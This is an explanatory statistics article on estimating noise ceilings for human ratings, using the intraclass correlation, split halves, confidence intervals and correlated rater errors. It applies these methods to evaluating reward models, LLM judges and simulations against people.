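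To test the system, the researchers collected 11,983 ratings from 921 people. The 969 items were 323 pairs of a word and a property, each in three conditions: with no sentence, with a sentence meant to weaken the association, and with one meant to strengthen it. Each person rated only 12 or 14 items, so different items had different raters, and the one-way form of the intraclass correlation fits.

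The number of ratings per item ranged from 8 to 20, but the formulas above assume the same number for every item. Kolling and colleagues therefore drew eight ratings at random for each item, all from different people, and computed the ICC and the model's correlation from that draw. They did this 20 times and averaged the ICCs and the correlations. Averaging the ratings themselves across draws would have brought more than eight people into each mean and made the ceiling for eight too low.

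As a check, they estimated the single-rating ICC from all the ratings together, using a formula for groups of unequal size. It was 0.400 with no sentence, 0.271 with a weakening sentence and 0.245 with a strengthening one. The Spearman–Brown formula with k = 8 gives 3.2/3.8 = 0.842 for the first, and its square root is 0.918.

| Condition | Single-rating ICC | Reliability of the mean of eight | Noise ceiling | Published ceiling, from the draws | SCRIBE's correlation | Published share of ceiling |
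|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sentence | 0.400 | 0.842 | 0.918 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 80% |
| Weakening sentence | 0.271 | 0.748 | 0.865 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 81% |
| Strengthening sentence | 0.245 | 0.722 | 0.850 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 75% |

The two approaches give almost exactly the same results. Using all the ratings, about 12 per item, raised SCRIBE's correlations to 0.75, 0.73 and 0.67. The ceilings also rose, so the correlations stayed at 80%, 80% and 75% of their ceilings.

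### The intraclass correlation and split halves

Kolling and colleagues also split the eight ratings into two halves of four, applied the Spearman–Brown correction and got the same ceilings to within 0.005. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) explain why the methods agree in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*. They compared split halves with a method that subtracts the estimated noise from the variance of the mean responses, then divides the result by that variance. Apart from a small difference in the denominators, this is the one-way ICC for a mean. When the split-half estimate is averaged over all possible splits, it differs from the other estimate only if the halves differ in how widely their means are spread. The two estimates were nearly identical in brain scans and electrode recordings of people who saw the same pictures many times.

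An estimate from a single split can still be inaccurate. There are three ways to divide Shrout and Fleiss's four raters into pairs, and the corrected reliabilities are 0.94, 0.94 and 0.89, compared with 0.91 from the consistency ICC. The ICC is the better default because it doesn't depend on a random split. Maier and colleagues likewise recommend the variance method for averages of repeated measurements.

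Split halves can account for rater severity without a choice of formula. If the same raters judged every item and each rater's ratings all go into the same half, constant differences in severity don't affect the correlation between the halves, and the result matches the consistency form. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) split its data this way, dividing 25 participants at random into groups of 12 and 13 and repeating the split 20 times. Shuffling the ratings separately for each item would let severity affect the correlation again. With an even number of raters, the expected result then equals that of the one-way formula, which is too low for this design.

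### How uncertain is the ceiling?

An ICC from a small sample can be far from the true value. AgreeStat's *Intraclass Correlation & Multivariate Analysis* works through lung measurements from 15 children, each measured four times. The one-way ICC for a single measurement is 0.752, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.557 to 0.894. Applying the same steps to both ends of that interval gives an interval for the ceiling. The ceiling is 0.87 (0.75 to 0.95) for a single measurement and 0.96 (0.91 to 0.99) for the mean of four.

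Ratings are usually noisier than lung measurements. Suppose the company estimates the ceiling from 20 responses with five ratings each and gets 0.845. If the signal and the noise both follow bell curves, the 95% interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.93. A model with a correlation of 0.75 could then be anywhere from about 80% of the ceiling to above the ceiling, even before allowing for the uncertainty in the 0.75. With 200 responses, the interval narrows to about 0.80 to 0.88.

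Adding items usually improves the estimate more than adding raters. For a fixed total number of ratings, AgreeStat recommends about five raters per item, so with 140 ratings, 28 items with five raters each are better than 14 items with ten. Any estimate requires at least two raters per item, and ten Hove and colleagues advise at least three.

When reliability is low, W can exceed B by chance, which makes the estimate negative. In the street-safety study, a single rating had a reliability of about 0.14. At that reliability, roughly a quarter of studies with two ratings for each of 20 photographs would get a negative ICC. A negative ICC has no real square root, so researchers often set it to zero. Maier and colleagues show that this biases the average ceiling upwards when the signal is weak, because it raises negative estimates to zero but leaves overestimates unchanged.

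Further from zero, taking the square root introduces a small bias in the other direction. For example, estimated reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.82 have a mean of 0.71, whose square root is 0.843, but the mean of their square roots is 0.840. Averaging the reliabilities over splits and then taking the root once, as Maier and colleagues do, is better. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* takes the root for each split first, which causes a problem if even one split has a negative reliability estimate, because a negative number has no real square root.

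Bootstrapping gives an interval without assuming normal distributions, by drawing many new samples from the data with replacement and recomputing the result for each. Kolling and colleagues resampled items, and their intervals for the reliability correspond to ceilings of 0.91 to 0.93 with no sentence, 0.84 to 0.88 with a weakening sentence and 0.81 to 0.87 with a strengthening one. Resampling items is nearly enough in their design, because different items have different raters. If the same five people had rated everything, every new sample would contain those five, and the interval would not include the uncertainty from choosing them.

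The usual remedy is to resample items and raters together. Neuromatch, which publishes neuroscience tutorials, teaches this two-factor bootstrap for comparing models. When used to estimate a ceiling, the simple version inflates reliability, because drawing raters with replacement often picks the same person twice, and the two copies agree perfectly. With five raters judging every helpfulness response, this would raise the typical reliability from 0.77 to about 0.84. The spread of the bootstrap results is still informative, but their centre needs correcting. It also makes sense to recompute the model's correlation in each bootstrap sample, since the same noisy ratings affect both the correlation and the ceiling.

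Sampling error can push a noise-corrected correlation above 1, the maximum for a true correlation. Kolling and colleagues gathered their ratings in two rounds, and the item means from the two rounds correlated at 1.02 to 1.03 after correction for noise.

James (2026) writes in *Counting on Consensus* that language technology researchers report the ICC less often than psychologists and medical researchers do. James recommends publishing confidence intervals and describing which raters saw which items. Ten Hove and colleagues recommend also reporting all the variance components, which readers can use to calculate the ceiling for another design or number of raters.

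### A ceiling for individuals and a score for averages

Even the right form of ICC gives the wrong ceiling if it describes single ratings when the model has to predict means. The reward model that correlates 0.70 with the helpfulness signal correlates 0.59 with five-rating means. That is above the single-rating ceiling of 0.577, so the model would seem to have nothing left to explain. The correct ceiling is 0.845, and the model has reached only 70% of it. The reverse mistake makes a model look too weak. The same model correlates 0.40 with single ratings, which is 70% of the correct ceiling of 0.577 but only 48% of 0.845.

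Seyed-Mahdi Khaligh-Razavi and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte made a mistake of the first kind in 2014, when they compared computer models of vision with activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area that helps recognise objects. They averaged the human data across participants to compare them with data from macaques, but their noise ceilings reflected the variability between individual participants. They wrote that their best model, which combined layers of the image-recognition network AlexNet with outputs trained to tell categories apart, "fully explains" the human data.

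In *Noise ceiling on the crossvalidated performance of reweighted models of representational dissimilarity*, Storrs, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2020) corrected the noise ceilings in an earlier paper. They write that the original ceilings should not have appeared, and that computing suitable ones was not trivial because the model's weights had been fitted to data. With the new ceilings, the best model no longer reaches even the lower estimate of the ceiling, although the shortfall is not statistically significant. They concede that the phrase "fully explains" appears overstated, but say that the earlier paper's other claims are unaffected.

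## Reading a model's score against the ceiling and against a typical rater

Suppose a reward model's scores correlate 0.60 with the five-rating helpfulness means. Developers could compare this figure with how well two raters agree, how well one rater predicts a group of others, or the noise ceiling. Researchers have called all three a ceiling, but the model looks excellent against the first and mediocre against the last.

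### Three yardsticks for the same score

Each response in the helpfulness data has its own random raters, and two ratings of the same response correlate at 0.333. A single rating correlates more strongly with the mean of the four others, because that mean contains less noise. The expected correlation is √0.333 × √0.667 = 0.471. Researchers estimate it by setting one rater aside, correlating that rater's scores with the average of the rest, and repeating this for every rater. This leave-one-rater-out correlation describes a typical rater. The figures of 0.752 and 0.461 for a typical person's beauty ratings were also leave-one-rater-out correlations.

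| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One rating with another | 0.333 |
| One rating with the mean of the four others | 0.471 |
| The reward model with the mean of five | 0.60 |
| The signal with the mean of five (the noise ceiling) | 0.845 |

The model beats a typical rater but reaches only 71% of the ceiling. The comparison with the rater slightly favours the model, because its predictions were scored against means of five ratings, which are less noisy than the means of four used for the rater. Against means of four, the model would correlate 0.58, still well above the rater's 0.471.

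The rater must be left out of the mean, because a single rating makes up a fifth of the mean of all five and so correlates 0.683 with it. The model's 0.60 would then look worse than a typical person's score. Rater severity has a smaller effect. If we correlate one person's ratings of many responses with the other raters' means, that person's severity is constant and drops out, which raises the expected correlation from 0.471 to 0.516.

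A typical rater is easy to beat when single ratings are noisy. One helpfulness rating correlates 0.577 with the signal, so a model needs to reach only 58% of the ceiling to match a single rater. The mean of m ratings correlates √(m/(m + 2)) with the signal, which gives 0.71 for m = 2. The reward model is therefore about as accurate as the average of two raters. The street-safety classifier reached only 36% of its ceiling, but that is close to the roughly 37% to 40% that a single rater of those photographs would reach.

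### Why a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other

A comparison between two raters includes noise from both, while a comparison between a model and a rater includes only the rater's noise. A flawed model can therefore agree with a rater more closely than a second rater does, as long as the model's errors reduce agreement less than the second rater's noise would.

With labels, too, a model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose 70% of people would call a response helpful and 30% would call it unhelpful. Two random people give it the same label with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. A model that always calls it helpful agrees with a random person 70% of the time.

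Language researchers nevertheless treated agreement between raters as an upper limit for many years. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of this belief. They found explicit statements of it by prominent researchers, but none of the papers that stated it cited a source that established it, and neither Boguslav and Cohen nor a professional literature search service could find one.

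They also found six papers describing 20 systems that scored above the agreement between raters. The tasks included finding heart attacks in health records, detecting lies in trial recordings and spotting misplaced stress in the German of French speakers. These 20 systems had a median score of 0.836, compared with a median agreement of 0.75. The systems that fell short had a median score of 0.587, compared with a median agreement of 0.765.

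Some of these comparisons score the system by one measure and the raters by another. Most of the papers scored systems by F1, which combines the share of a system's positive labels that are correct with the share of true positives it finds. Researchers often measure agreement between raters by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Boguslav and Cohen argue that the two measures coincide in tasks such as marking names in a text, where chance agreement is close to zero. When chance agreement is higher, kappa is stricter, so a system scored by F1 can appear to beat raters scored by kappa for that reason alone.

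Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided this problem by using the same measure on both sides of the comparison. In their simulation, every item has one feature, x, drawn from a bell curve. Each of two raters labels an item 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and 0 otherwise. Both label all 100 test items, and each labels half of the 1,000 training items. A logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a label, learns from the training labels and predicts the test labels.

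Over 100 repetitions, the model's average F1 against the raters was 0.67, while the raters' F1 against each other was 0.58. Kappa was about 0.35 for the model and 0.16 between the raters. The model scores higher because it always predicts the more likely label, whereas each rater sometimes chooses the other label.

With these probabilities, two raters' labels should correlate at about 0.17, so the ceiling is √0.17, or about 0.42. This model can reach the ceiling by reporting the probabilities themselves, but rounding each one to 0 or 1 lowers the correlation to about 0.35.

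Richie and colleagues then made the simulation less favourable to the model. They gave the raters different thresholds for a positive label, varied how consistently the raters applied them, hid a second feature from the model, and added noise to the model's choices. The model had the higher average F1 in 46 of the 54 combinations of these settings. All eight losses came when the raters used the hidden feature, and in seven of them the model's choices were also noisy. In the eighth, the raters had identical thresholds and were very consistent, so they had little noise for the model to avoid.

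Differences between the two raters' thresholds helped the model, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each rater than they were to each other. In the combination that Richie and colleagues consider realistic, with slightly different thresholds, a mildly important hidden feature and a kappa of 0.61 between raters, the model still agreed with the raters more than they agreed with each other.

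*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) cites a similar result from 1970, when the psychologist Lewis Goldberg found that a model trained only to imitate experts could predict new cases better than the experts could.

A model can agree with people and still be wrong. For tasks with a correct but unknown label, Xu, Walder and Xu derive limits on accuracy from agreement alone. If raters tend to be right on the same items, a typical rater's accuracy can't exceed the square root of the average agreement between raters. Raters who agree on 64% of items are right on at most 80%, on average. A model that matches the majority label on 85% of items would be at least 85% accurate, and so more accurate than a typical rater. This lower limit holds only if the model is at least as likely to give the right label as any particular wrong one on items that the majority gets wrong.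 A model that has learned the raters' shared mistakes may not meet that condition.

### A typical rater and the ceiling in two recent studies

In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) report both a typical rater's score and a ceiling. They asked 304 people how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person had a certain feature, such as a chiselled jawline. Participants rated 316 features on a scale from 1 to 7, giving about 17 ratings for each combination of feature and gender. Sixteen language models answered the same questions. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, had an average correlation of 0.669 with the mean human ratings.

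The paper's formula for the ceiling, the square root of ICC(1,k), is correct, but one sentence in the appendix gives ICC(1,k) itself as the upper bound on a model's correlation. The appendix also presents the leave-one-rater-out value as a ceiling, and gives sampling noise as the reason models may exceed either figure. That reason is right for the square root of ICC(1,k), but a good model should exceed the leave-one-rater-out value even with unlimited data.

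The choice of benchmark affects one of the paper's main findings, that models match human judgements of women and non-binary people better than judgements of men. The raw correlations don't always show this. GPT-4o's were 0.74 for women, 0.63 for men and 0.57 for non-binary people. But raters also agreed least about non-binary people, so the models' scores for that group are compared with a lower benchmark.

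A typical rater's score falls much more than the ceiling when ratings become noisier. With 17 ratings per item, a drop in single-rating reliability from 0.33 to 0.15 lowers the typical rater's leave-one-rater-out value from 0.54 to 0.33, but lowers the ceiling only from 0.95 to 0.87. If a model's correlation fell by a fifth with the same drop in reliability, the model would move further ahead of the typical rater but further below the ceiling. The ceiling is the better reference for comparing a model's scores across groups of items with different amounts of noise.

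Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, used human agreement to check an AI judge. They studied image generators that write a plan before drawing, and had a vision-language model score how well each picture matched a description, from 0 to 2. Four people scored 168 of the pictures on the same scale. The judge's scores correlated 0.698 with the mean of the four, while each person's correlated between 0.587 and 0.657 with the mean of the other three.

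The judge again had an easier target than the raters, because a mean of four ratings is less noisy than a mean of three. The human correlations imply a single-rating reliability of about 0.51. Against means of three, the judge's correlation would have been about 0.68, still higher than any of the four people's. The ceiling for a mean of four is about 0.90, so the judge reached 78% of it and was roughly as accurate as one and a half raters. These figures apply to a sample with equal numbers of pictures at each of the judge's three scores. In an ordinary sample, the judge's and the raters' correlations could shift by different amounts.

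A second test revealed a bias that the correlations had not shown. Two people scored pictures for 40 new prompts, each drawn under four conditions. The judge rated pictures made from a short reference description 0.38 points higher than those made from the generator's own plan. In the two people's scores, the difference was 0.03, with a standard error of 0.11. A judge can therefore agree with people better than they agree with each other and still favour one kind of picture. Xu, Zeng and Zhao dropped the claim that the reference descriptions worked better.

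### Dividing by the ceiling

Many researchers report a ceiling-normalised score, which for the reward model is

$$\frac{\text{model's correlation}}{\text{noise ceiling}}=\frac{0.60}{0.845}\approx 0.71$$

This ratio, 0.71, estimates the model's correlation with the signal. Its square, 0.50, is the share of the signal's variance that the model can explain once its scores are on the right scale. One paper could therefore report 71% of the ceiling and another 50% of the explainable variance for the same model.

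Dividing a model's correlation by the ceiling allows fair comparisons between tests with different numbers of ratings, but it magnifies errors when the ceiling is low. With a ceiling of 0.20, an error of 0.05 in the correlation changes the normalised score by 25 percentage points.

A normalised score above 100% can come from chance, from using a ceiling for single ratings when the model predicts mean ratings, or from training the model on the test raters, so that it learns errors they share. Capping such scores at 100% hides the problem and makes an average over many tasks too low, because it removes chance overestimates but not chance underestimates.

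The ratio needs its own confidence interval. Suppose the company tested its reward model on 200 responses with five ratings each. The 95% interval is about 0.50 to 0.68 for the correlation and 0.80 to 0.88 for the ceiling. Dividing the lowest correlation by the highest ceiling, and the highest correlation by the lowest ceiling, gives a range from 57% to 85%. This range is too wide because samples with an unusually high ceiling also tend to have a high correlation. Bootstrapping the whole ratio by resampling responses gives an interval of about 61% to 81%. With only 20 responses, the interval would be roughly 40% to 100%.

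### Noise in the model's own outputs

Models can be noisy too. A language model used as a judge may give the same answer a 6 on one run and a 7 on the next, and two copies of a network trained from different random starting points will make somewhat different predictions. This noise lowers the correlation with human ratings in the same way as rating noise:

$$\text{observed correlation}=\text{correlation without noise}\times\sqrt{\text{human reliability}}\times\sqrt{\text{model reliability}}$$

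*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* calculates noise ceilings for networks that predict how authentic AI-generated images look to people. The mean ratings had a reliability of 0.67, which puts the ordinary ceiling at 0.82. The researchers trained each of six network designs ten times, varying the random starting point and the split of the data. Predictions from different copies of the same design correlated between 0.81 and 0.91. Combining these correlations with the reliability of the human ratings lowered the ceiling to between 0.74 and 0.78.

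The best single networks correlated about 0.63 with the human ratings, which is 77% of the ordinary ceiling and 81% of the adjusted one. For VGG19, a less stable design, the figures are 68% and 76%. The adjustment raises the percentage most for unstable designs, but someone who runs a single copy still gets its noise. The adjusted figure is therefore a poor basis for choosing a network to use, though it is useful for judging how much a design could improve if its predictions were more stable.

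When the researchers averaged the outputs of all 60 networks, the correlation rose to 0.73, or 89% of the ordinary ceiling. Removing the differences between copies of a single design would have raised its correlation from 0.63 to only about 0.66. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from combining different designs, although the researchers tested the average on a different split of the images.

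Developers can do the same with a language model judge by running it several times. If the company's model scored 0.60 on one run, and its runs correlated 0.80 with each other, the average of very many runs would correlate 0.67 with the five-rating means, which is 79% of the ceiling, compared with 71% for a single run.

### Dividing by people's own consistency

When a model has to predict one person's answers instead of a group's average, the natural comparison is how well people repeat their own answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then gave a language model the transcripts and had it answer surveys as each person would. The participants answered the same surveys twice, two weeks apart.

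On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the simulated people matched the real ones 68.85% of the time. The participants matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of 0.85. Simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and politics reached 0.71. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, the widely quoted 85% is the normalised figure, not the raw agreement rate. Random guessing would have scored about 33%, not zero.

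Normalised accuracy can exceed 100%, because a person's two sets of answers both contain noise, just as two raters' answers do. Suppose someone would answer yes to a question nine times out of ten. Two of that person's answers would match 82% of the time, but a model that always says yes would be right 90% of the time, so its normalised accuracy would be 90/82, or about 110%. If every survey question had two options and this kind of inconsistency, the best possible accuracy would be about 90%, and the simulations would have reached 77% of it.

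For personality traits, Park and colleagues divided the simulations' correlation by the correlation between the two sets of answers, without taking the square root. This made little difference, because the second correlation was 0.95 and its square root is 0.97. Calculating the ratio separately for each person was a bigger problem. With only five traits and five economic games per person, some people's two sets of answers had a correlation close to zero, and dividing by it produced extreme values. The normalised correlation averaged 0.80 for the traits and 0.66 for the games, but the standard deviations across people were 1.88 and 2.83. Dividing the average correlation by the average consistency is much more stable.

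A later version of the paper, retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, uses a newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5, and puts more weight on raw scores. Simulations based on both interviews and surveys matched their real counterparts on 73% of the survey answers, while people matched their own answers on 80%. For personality, the researchers now use Spearman's correction, which includes the square root and, for some simulations, accounts for noise between the model's runs. The correction raises the correlation from 0.86 to 0.88.

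The results from the games show that a normalised correlation isn't enough to judge a model. In the later version, none of the prompted simulations predicted people's choices more closely than guessing the average choice in each game for every person, yet their correlations with people's choices were between 0.45 and 0.57. Nearly everyone makes larger offers in the same games, so a simulation's predictions can correlate with a person's five choices even if they reflect little about that person.

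### Could the model replace a rater?

A company that pays for ratings may care less about the ceiling than about whether it can replace a human rater with a model. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test for this decision. The test needs at least three raters and between 50 and 100 items.

The test leaves out one rater at a time. For each item, it compares how close the model's score and the excluded rater's score are to the remaining raters' scores. Suppose five raters score response A 5.5, 7.9, 4.4, 6.5 and 6.2, and the model gives it 6.0. With rater 2 left out, the model's typical distance from the other four ratings (the root of the mean squared difference) is 0.88 and rater 2's is 2.39, so the model does better on this item. The test then compares the share of all items on which the model does at least as well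 as the rater with the share on which the rater does at least as well as the model.

Because people cost more, Calderon and colleagues subtract an allowance, ε, from the rater's share before comparing it with the model's. With ε = 0.2, a model that wins 45% of items and loses 55% can still pass, given enough items. A significance test, corrected for running several such tests, then checks whether the model's advantage over each rater is larger than chance would explain. The model passes overall if it beats at least half of the raters.

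To compare models, Calderon and colleagues average, for each model, the share of items on which it does at least as well as the excluded rater. In the helpfulness data, the ceiling for this average is 75% if the noise follows a bell curve. Even a model that predicted the signal perfectly would lose the other comparisons, because the excluded rater is sometimes closer to the others by chance. The model with a correlation of 0.60 would win about 65% if its scores were on the raters' scale, and another random rater would win 50%. Unlike a correlation, this measure penalises a model whose scores are all two points too high.

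Calderon and colleagues tried six language models with several prompting methods on ten datasets, and at least one combination passed the test on nine of them. The test rewards closeness to the other raters, so a rater with an unusual but reasonable opinion can score lower than a model that repeats the common one. For subjective tasks, they propose a variant that gives weight to minority opinions.

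The original test suits datasets in which the same people rate everything. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends it to datasets in which different people rate different items. It repeatedly draws a sample of items and several human ratings for each, then replaces one rating per item with the model's. The model passes if agreement within the panels that include it is not meaningfully lower than within the all-human panels. In the helpfulness data, replacing one of five ratings with the reward model's score would raise the average correlation between pairs from 0.33 to 0.36. In tests of 18 language models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, the models passed in about half of the set-ups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

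## When raters are not independent

The formulas so far assume that raters' errors are independent. Real raters may all like long answers, discuss the items with each other, or bring the same personal preferences to every batch. The ICC counts a bias shared by the whole population as signal, so the ceiling is right for predicting ratings, but a model that reaches it has learned the bias too. The ICC also counts an error shared by only one panel as signal, which makes the ceiling too high because another panel would not repeat the error. It counts lasting personal tastes as noise, but a model trained on the same people can learn them and score above the ceiling.

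### A bias that everyone shares

Suppose that everyone in the rater population likes long answers, whatever they contain. This is a shared error, and averaging more ratings doesn't remove it. The item variance of 1.0 in the helpfulness data then has two parts, the variance of true quality, Q, and the variance of the shared error, B. Let Q be 0.6 and B be 0.4, and assume for simplicity that length has nothing to do with quality. With noise variance V in a single rating,

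$$\text{ceiling}=\sqrt{\frac{Q+B}{Q+B+V/k}}=\sqrt{\frac{1.0}{1.4}}=0.845$$

This is the same ceiling as before, because a shared bias raises agreement among the five raters as much as a shared insight does. A model that reproduced only quality would have Q instead of Q + B in the numerator, and its correlation with the ratings would be √(0.6/1.4) = 0.655. A model at the ceiling reproduces quality plus the shared bias, so its correlation with quality is √(Q/(Q + B)) = 0.775.

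| Model's output | Correlation with the five-rating means | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| The signal, including the liking for length | 0.845 | 0.775 |
| Quality alone | 0.655 | 1 |
| The liking for length alone | 0.535 | 0 |

The model in the last row uses no information about quality and still reaches 63% of the ceiling. With 100 ratings per response, the ceiling would rise to 0.99, but the model that uses only quality would reach at most 0.77. The bias would be less of a problem if longer answers also tended to be better.

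A shared error can reverse the ranking of two AI models. *Averaging Bias* (2026) sets out a simple model of how people judge whether a text is faithful to its source. A strict rater calls a text faithful only if the source supports every part of it, while a biased rater accepts it once the number of supported parts reaches some lower threshold. Suppose each text has five parts, each with an independent 80% chance of being supported, and every rater tolerates one unsupported part. The raters agree perfectly, so the reliability and the ceiling are both 1. An automatic checker that correctly requires all five parts to be supported correlates only 0.42 with their labels, while one that reports the share of supported parts correlates 0.83. With strict raters, the figures would be 1.00 and 0.78.

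More raters from the same population can't reveal a bias they all share, so the company needs a group without that bias, such as experts. Unofficial Google Data Science describes cross-replication reliability, which measures how well a rating from one group matches a rating from the other. Dividing it by the square root of the product of the two groups' reliabilities, as in Spearman's correction, gives a normalised agreement corrected for rating noise.

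Suppose experts ignore length and a single expert rating has a noise variance of 1.0, so its reliability is 0.6/1.6 = 0.375. An ordinary rating and an expert rating would then correlate at 0.274. Normalising gives 0.274/(√0.333 × √0.375) = 0.775, the correlation between the crowd's signal and quality. In the Google study of advertisements, the new tools brought the generalists' single ratings only slightly closer to the experts'. The improvement was much larger after normalisation, because noise had hidden part of it. This method would still not detect any bias that the experts share with the crowd.

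### Errors that only one panel shares

Raters can also make the same mistake because of how they worked. They may have talked about the response, copied from each other or seen it straight after a terrible one. Let r be the correlation between two raters' errors about the same response. The noise variance of the mean is then

$$\frac{V}{k}\left[1+(k-1)r\right]$$

With V = 2, five raters and r = 0.2, the error variance of the mean rating is 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72, instead of the 0.4 it would be if the raters were independent. The true reliability is 1.0/1.72 = 0.58, and the ceiling is √0.58 = 0.76.

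The ICC gives a higher ceiling because it estimates the item variance from how strongly ratings of the same response vary together, which here includes the common error. The estimate is S + rV = 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4, where S is the variance of the signal. The reliability therefore appears to be 1.4/1.72 = 0.81 and the ceiling 0.90. Against this inflated ceiling, a perfect model would seem to have reached only 85% of what was possible, and its developers might spend months trying to improve it.

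Five raters with correlated errors contain less information than five independent ones. The effective number of raters is

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}=\frac{5}{1.8}\approx 2.8$$

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) gives the general result that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. The table shows how the helpfulness ratings would behave if the raters' errors had a correlation of 0.2.

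| Raters per response | Effective number | Ceiling from the ICC | Correct ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 0.58 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The effective number of raters can't exceed 1/r, so at this error correlation a hundred raters are equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. Yet someone reading the ICC would conclude that the company has almost eliminated the noise.

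Researchers have measured how many independent votes a panel of AI judges is effectively worth. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models from seven model families and found that they were worth about two votes. The panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member on any dataset. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt had an average error correlation of 0.36 and were worth about 2.6 votes. Judges from the same family correlated at 0.53 and judges from different families at 0.34, so mixing families helped only modestly. These figures don't carry over to people, whose errors may be more varied.

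The formula uses the correlation between errors, which is lower than the correlation between ratings. In the example, two ratings of a response correlate at 0.47 but their errors correlate at 0.2. Using 0.47 by mistake would give 1.7 effective raters instead of 2.8. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) avoids a version of this mistake by calculating the correlation separately for items with correct and incorrect answers. Two language models had seemed to make unusually correlated errors across repeated judgements, but the difference disappeared when the two groups were separated. Their judgements had agreed because the models were accurate.

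Helpfulness has no answer key, so the company has to prevent errors that raters share or estimate them indirectly. Showing each rater the responses in a different random order turns most order effects into ordinary noise. Keeping raters apart prevents discussion and copying.

### When raters use the same AI

A tool that raters share can affect a panel more than conversation does. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked crowd workers to label 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt, choosing from 20 themes. Some worked unaided, and others saw GPT-4's suggested labels.

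When they couldn't see GPT-4's suggested labels, at least three of the five raters applied 40% of them, and all five applied 8%. When they saw the suggestions, at least three applied between 81% and 87%. All five applied 38% when the interface highlighted the suggested labels in advance. The theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 excerpts to 19 when the suggestions appeared as text. Raters felt more confident with the suggestions but didn't work faster.

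GPT-4 then appeared to be much better at the task, although its labels were the same. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the majority labels of unaided raters and 0.79 against those of raters who had seen its suggestions as text. Schroeder and colleagues point out that giving several raters the same suggestions also increases their agreement, which researchers normally take as a sign of good data.

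In the example with a ceiling of 0.90, a model can't predict who happened to speak first in the discussion, but a suggestion from GPT-4 depends only on the excerpt. GPT-4 could therefore reach the inflated ceiling, and similar models could come closer to it. Llama's labels matched GPT-4's with an F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the unaided human majority, so labels made with GPT-4's help would probably favour Llama too.

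Suggestions don't always influence raters much. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compares labels from people who saw a proposed name for an object with labels from people who didn't. The proposed name clearly influenced raters of everyday photographs in the Pascal VOC dataset, but had little or no effect on raters of driving scenes in KITTI. The influence depended on how ambiguous the images were and how easily people could tell the classes apart.

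Crowd workers may also consult a chatbot without telling anyone. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded keystrokes and pasted text while 250 people answered a survey in the summer of 2025. They suspected AI use by under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, though they could not confirm individual cases. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* puts the share at about 9% among 928 people on Prolific, including those who got answers from other outside sources. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers. Forty-four had noticed AI-generated answers, and 14 of those 44 had noticed that different workers' answers were very similar.

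The difference between the two platforms is more important than it looks, because two raters share a chatbot's error only if both use it. Suppose a chatbot always gives the same score to a given response, and its errors are as large as a single person's. If a share p of raters submit its score and the rest work independently, the error correlation is p². If p is 9%, the correlation is below 0.01, and five raters are as informative as 4.8 independent ones. If p is 80%, the correlation is 0.64, and five raters are as informative as 1.4 independent ones. All three studies concern written answers, and people may be less tempted to use a chatbot when they only have to move a slider. But the main method of detection relies on pasted text, so it wouldn't work with a slider.

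### Tastes that a model can learn

Suppose the residual variance of 1.5 in the helpfulness data consists of 1.0 from raters' lasting tastes and 0.5 from momentary noise, such as tiredness and slips.

If the same five people rate every response, the consistency ICC treats all 1.5 as noise and gives a ceiling of 0.877. But if rater 3 marks long answers down every time, the panel's mean for long answers will be lower in the training data and the test data alike. A model can learn this pattern from the responses and the mean ratings, without knowing that rater 3 exists. With taste variance T and momentary variance E, it can reach

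$$\sqrt{\frac{S+T/k}{S+(T+E)/k}}=\sqrt{\frac{1.0+0.2}{1.0+0.3}}=0.961$$

A score of 0.95 would exceed the ceiling of 0.877 without any error in the arithmetic. The ICC describes how well a model could predict panels drawn from the whole population, but this model's data all come from one panel.

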